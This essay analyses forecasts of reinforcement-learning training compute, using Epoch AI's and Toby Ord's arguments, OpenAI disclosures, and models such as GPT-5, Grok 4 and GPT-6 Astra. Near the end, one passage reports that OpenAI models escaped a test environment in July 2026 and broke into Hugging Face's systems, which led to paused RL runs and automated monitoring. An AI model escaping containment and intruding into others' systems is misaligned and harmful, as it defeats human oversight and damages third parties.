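Epoch AI assumes that RL compute keeps growing tenfold every three to five months, which is a factor of 250 to 10,000 a year. Total training compute at the frontier was growing only about fourfold a year. RL compute is part of that total, so once it reaches the frontier it can grow only as fast as the frontier does.

Suppose RL compute starts g orders of magnitude below the frontier and takes m months to grow tenfold. It catches up after t months, where

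t = g / (1/m − log₁₀(4)/12)

The second term in the brackets is the frontier's own growth, about 0.05 orders of magnitude a month.

| Months per tenfold increase | Gap of 10 times | Gap of 100 times | Gap of 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.5 months | 7 months | 11 months |
| 4 | 5 months | 10 months | 15 months |
| 5 | 7 months | 13 months | 20 months |

If RL compute was two orders of magnitude below the frontier when o3 was released in April 2025, it would have reached the frontier in November 2025, February 2026 or May 2026, depending on how fast it grew. Epoch AI's estimate was "perhaps within a year". Epoch AI also made the looser claim that growth could slow within about a year for any gap under three orders of magnitude. For a gap close to three, that holds only at the fastest of these growth rates.

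The weakest input is the size of the gap between o3 and the frontier. Epoch AI started from near its original estimate for DeepSeek-R1, about 2.2 orders of magnitude below 10²⁶ FLOP. If o3 was instead three orders of magnitude below the frontier, as the token count DeepSeek later published would suggest, convergence could have taken until December 2026.

The time per tenfold increase is also uncertain, because it is estimated from a single interval, the one between o1 and o3. OpenAI released o3 four months after o1, but it had published scores for the full o1 in September 2024, seven months before o3 came out. At seven months per tenfold increase, a gap of two orders of magnitude would take almost 22 months to close. The frontier's growth rate affects the estimate much less. If it were fivefold a year instead of fourfold, the middle estimate of 10 months would grow by less than two weeks.

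Epoch AI said that progress in reasoning models "may" slow after convergence, and the chart from OpenAI's April livestream allows a rough estimate of how much. With one tenfold step every four months, RL compute grows by three orders of magnitude a year before convergence and by 0.6 afterwards. If scores depended on RL compute alone, yearly progress would fall to a fifth of its earlier rate. On the log-odds line through the chart, a year's growth in RL compute would multiply the odds of a right answer on AIME by about 10 before convergence and by 1.6 after it.

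Scores don't depend on RL compute alone, and Epoch AI allowed that its forecast could be wrong in either direction. If better data and algorithms had caused most of the improvement so far, reasoning models could keep improving quickly after compute growth slowed. Progress could also stall sooner if developers ran out of suitable problems to train on.

Such problems can be scarce. Patel and AJ give the example of Alibaba, the Chinese developer of the Qwen models, which used fewer than 4,000 question-and-answer pairs in one RL stage. Each pair had to be absent from an earlier training phase and as hard as the model could handle. Labs also recruit people with science doctorates to write questions. Longer tasks slow training, because each round has to wait for the model to finish them.

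Four months after its first forecast, Epoch AI wrote in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that post-training compute, which includes RL, was growing so fast that the pace probably couldn't last "much more than a year". This moved the likely end of rapid growth from around the spring of 2026 to that autumn or later. Epoch AI cited an estimate of tenfold growth every four months, and suggested that growth was limited partly by how quickly developers could build RL environments, the settings in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards.

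### What another tenfold increase costs

Ord makes a related argument about cost. He compares RL compute with the same model's pretraining compute, whereas Epoch AI compares it with the largest runs anywhere. His worked cases follow from one formula. If P is pretraining compute and R is RL compute, a tenfold increase in R multiplies total training compute by

(P + 10R) / (P + R)

| RL compute before the increase | Total before | Total after | Total grows by |
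|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of P | 1.01P | 1.1P | 1.09 times |
| 10% of P | 1.1P | 2P | 1.8 times |
| 100% of P | 2P | 11P | 5.5 times |
| 1,000% of P | 11P | 101P | 9.2 times |

If scores follow a straight line on a logarithmic axis, every row brings the same gain, but the extra compute rises from 0.09P in the first row to 90P in the last. DeepSeek used about 4% as many GPU-hours for R1-Zero's RL as for pretraining. Increasing that RL tenfold would raise the total by only a third.

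For comparison with the factor of 5.5, OpenAI's total spending on research and development compute grew by a factor of 1.8, from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI, which relied on press reports of projected spending. The total covers all of the company's training runs and experiments.

In November 2025 Ord estimated that RL compute had grown roughly a millionfold while total training compute had at most doubled. He wrote that the next millionfold increase would multiply the total by a million. If RL and pretraining compute start out equal, the total would grow about 500,000-fold instead, which makes no practical difference to his conclusion.

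Ord chose a millionfold increase because he estimates that RL compute would have to grow by about that much to match the step from one GPT generation to the next, which took about 100 times the pretraining compute. To supply that much compute, Elon Musk's xAI would have to replace every GPU in its 200,000-GPU data centre with five new data centres of the same size. The training run would use five years of the world's electricity production. Ord expected one or two more jumps in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5, from 10 or 100 times more RL compute, and then the end of cheap RL scaling.

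The formula is hard to dispute, but estimates differ on how much RL improves a model compared with pretraining. If a millionfold increase in RL compute matches a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, then tripling pretraining compute helps as much as multiplying RL compute by 27. Epoch AI wrote that the methods developers found around September 2024 made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. These claims lead to very different compute budgets, but they don't flatly contradict each other, because Epoch AI was describing a time when post-training took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and early gains may have been unusually large.

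A developer that splits its compute equally between pretraining and RL, and then gets 5.5 times as much in total, could put all of the extra into RL, increasing RL compute tenfold. Or it could make both stages 5.5 times larger, which on Ord's exchange rate would be worth almost three tenfold increases in RL. If gains from both stages keep rising with the logarithm of compute, the best split on his numbers gives RL only a third as much compute as pretraining. On Epoch AI's claim, RL should get at least as much as pretraining. The calculation from Ord's numbers assumes that the developer has enough good text to keep scaling up pretraining, and Epoch AI lists a shortage of such text as a possible bottleneck.

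### Expectations inside OpenAI

OpenAI's researchers expected RL to take a much larger share than Ord's numbers would justify. Dan Roberts, a physicist at the company, said so at an event run by his former employer, the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. Sequoia published the video in May 2025 as *9 Years to AGI?* (2025), and the talk has also been translated into Chinese as *九年內實現AGI?* (2025).

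Roberts described a chart of the compute behind successive models. In it, GPT-4o used only pretraining compute, o1 added some RL compute, and o3 added perhaps a little more. Future models might use a great deal of RL compute, and later still it might dominate completely. He said that the chart was schematic but right in direction, and he gave no units or amounts for any model, so the talk does not help to estimate o3's RL compute. "A little more" is a strange way to describe a tenfold increase, unless RL compute was so small next to pretraining that ten times as much still looked minor. That fits most outside estimates, but a casual remark about a schematic chart is weak evidence.

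Roberts called the view contrarian and illustrated it with a well-known slide by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, in which pretraining is a large cake and RL is the cherry on top. Roberts wanted to keep pretraining about the same size and make RL much larger, which he described as crushing the cake with a giant cherry.

This contradicts Epoch AI's forecast less than it seems to. If pretraining stays the same size while RL grows, RL soon makes up nearly all of the total training compute, and each further tenfold increase in RL then requires nearly ten times the total. Roberts's plan for supplying that compute was to raise $500 billion, build data centres in Abilene, Texas, train models on them, and use the revenue to build more. RL compute would then grow only as fast as data centres could be built, as Epoch AI predicted. The main disagreement is over whether the later, expensive steps would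 be worth paying for, which Roberts believed and Ord doubts.

Roberts also said that OpenAI needed a new science of scaling, and that with RL and test-time compute it had to rethink what scaling meant. Before training GPT-4, the company had predicted the model's final loss, a measure of its prediction error, from much smaller runs. His remarks suggest that OpenAI's confidence in May 2025 did not come from RL scaling laws as reliable as those it had for pretraining.

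The nine years in the talk's title come from the growth in the length of task AI agents can complete, not from the tenfold step. Roberts noted that this length was doubling every seven months and stood at about an hour. Einstein took about eight years to develop general relativity, and getting from one hour to eight years takes about 16 doublings, or a little over nine years.

Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, was also optimistic in Sequoia Capital's interview *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. He expected 2025 to be "the year of reasoning" because a new technique often comes with an overhang of compute, data and efficiency improvements that developers can quickly use. Developers eventually use up an overhang, so his reasoning fits a burst of growth followed by a slowdown.

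In June 2025 Patel and AJ reprinted Roberts's chart with the caption "Where the labs want to go". It is safest to read the chart as a statement of the labs' intent.

### GPT-5 and Grok 4

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, just under four months after o3. Ord compared the two models' published token curves on SWE-bench and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and found that o3 needed about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5. He had found the same threefold gap between o1 and o3, so he wrote that GPT-5 would fit the pattern if OpenAI had trained it with ten times o3's RL compute.

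If so, growth was still on the schedule Epoch AI had assumed. But the inference relies on the exchange rate from o1 and o3 to estimate GPT-5's compute, so it can't also test that rate. Other improvements could have produced part of the gap, as they could between o1 and o3. OpenAI published no RL compute figure for GPT-5.

Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 very likely used less total training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. A smaller pretraining run also changes the forecasts. If pretraining takes a tenth of the compute of the largest runs, RL compute can equal it while still far below the frontier. The developer then has room for roughly one more tenfold increase in RL compute, but that increase would multiply the model's total training compute by about 5.5. Ord's limit, where RL compute matches pretraining compute, would therefore arrive before Epoch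 AI's, where RL compute reaches the scale of the largest runs.

When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a slide indicating that the model used ten times the RL compute of Grok 3's reasoning version, apparently about as much as pretraining. Lambert (2025) points out in *xAI's Grok 4* that the slide's vertical axis had no labels and warns against treating it as precise. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million, based partly on assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up from Grok 3. If the slide's proportions are right and cost is proportional to compute, another tenfold increase in RL would raise the training cost to about $2.7 billion.

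### OpenAI's disclosures in 2026

Epoch AI had also predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5, which seems to have been correct. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as the product of its largest training run yet, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* reports that Greg Brockman called it OpenAI's first run on that many GPUs. OpenAI did not say how it divided the compute between pretraining and RL. Its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment".

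The number of GPUs allows a rough check on whether RL compute could have kept growing tenfold every four months. If OpenAI had devoted 100,000 GPUs entirely to RL for 100 days, and each was 2.5 times as fast as an H100 and ran at 30% utilisation, the run would have used about 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. There was time for four tenfold steps between the releases of o3 and Astra, which would have multiplied RL compute by 10,000.

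If o3's RL compute was 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the low scenario among the earlier estimates, four more tenfold steps would require 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 23 times what this hypothetical run could supply. If o3 used only 10²³ FLOP, they would require 10²⁷, which is still somewhat too much. With five months per step, growth from that lower starting point would reach about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which does fit. So OpenAI had probably stopped scaling RL compute at the o1-to-o3 pace by September 2026, unless o3 started from very little RL compute or OpenAI trained Astra for much longer than 100 days. This calculation gives only a bound and can't show when growth slowed or by how much.

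OpenAI said more about RL compute in the summer of 2026 than it had in 2025, for reasons unrelated to forecasts. In July, its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A month later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its "largest planned frontier RL run" was still on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted that run on 28 August and had held back some larger RL runs for future versions of Astra.

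These posts show that OpenAI was planning larger RL runs in 2026. They give no size for these runs, either as an amount or as a multiple of an earlier run.

The fullest account, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), reports that RL training compute fell sharply after 20 July, when the company shut down the service that ran training containers and restored it with new restrictions. OpenAI tightened the rules for Astra again on 7 August. In the following week, the GPUs it allocated to Astra-class models in the RL work it analysed fell by a further 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. OpenAI says the rise offset about 85% of the fall.

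The shares follow from those three percentages. If A is the allocation to Astra-class models before the change and O is the allocation to all others, then 0.172 × O = 0.85 × 0.592 × A, so O is about 2.9 times A. Astra-class models had about a quarter of the allocation before the change and about a tenth afterwards, while the total fell by only about 2%. The initial share was probably unusually low because OpenAI had restricted this work since July.

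Like the charts from 2024 and 2025, the figures give only ratios, not absolute amounts. They also count GPUs rather than FLOP, and they combine many experiments instead of covering the training of one model.

The new safeguards also make it less clear what counts as RL compute. OpenAI now runs automated monitors over all RL training that uses tools, for models at or above the capability of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. In its August post, OpenAI says monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. Under the rule of 8 FLOP per parameter and token, a quarter of RL compute goes into generating attempts, so monitoring would add about 5% to the total. That is small compared with a tenfold increase, but a developer could reasonably count it or leave it out.

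The pauses make the forecasts harder to test. Epoch AI predicted a slowdown because RL would catch up with the available hardware, but OpenAI held back its largest run in August for safety reasons. If OpenAI discloses that RL compute grew slowly in 2026, that alone won't show that hardware limits caused the slowdown.

### Whether capabilities slowed

Capability growth is easier to check, because outsiders can test the models. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Epoch AI puts the trend since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. In the two-order case, RL compute should have reached the frontier by May 2026 at the latest, but the index shows no slowdown around then.

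If RL compute had driven the whole index and its growth had fallen to a fifth, the index should have slowed to about 3 points a year. It plainly did not, so either RL compute had not yet reached the frontier or other improvements made up for its slower growth. The bound from Astra's GPU count favours the second explanation. One good candidate is total compute, since OpenAI used more for Astra than for any earlier model. Another is the use of RL in new domains, which can raise a broad index even if each domain gets only a modest amount of RL compute. Epoch AI wrote in February 2026 that much of the work since o3 had gone into applying RL to new domains instead of pushing it as far as possible in mathematics and coding.

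The steady index is therefore evidence against slower progress, which Epoch AI had raised only as a possibility. It provides little evidence about whether RL compute stopped growing tenfold every few months.

The index is also weak evidence against Ord. He had allowed for another jump or two after GPT-5, and his main claim was about what further gains would cost, which the index doesn't measure. It would rise by the same amount if a developer spent 5.5 times as much on training for the same improvement. It would count against his claim if the index kept rising at this rate for several more years without a large increase in training budgets or in the tokens models use per answer.

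The index may also overstate progress in general. Epoch AI found that capabilities began to improve faster around the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. It cautions that its measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and RL works best. Progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much in 2024, and if it stalled later, the index would be slow to show it.
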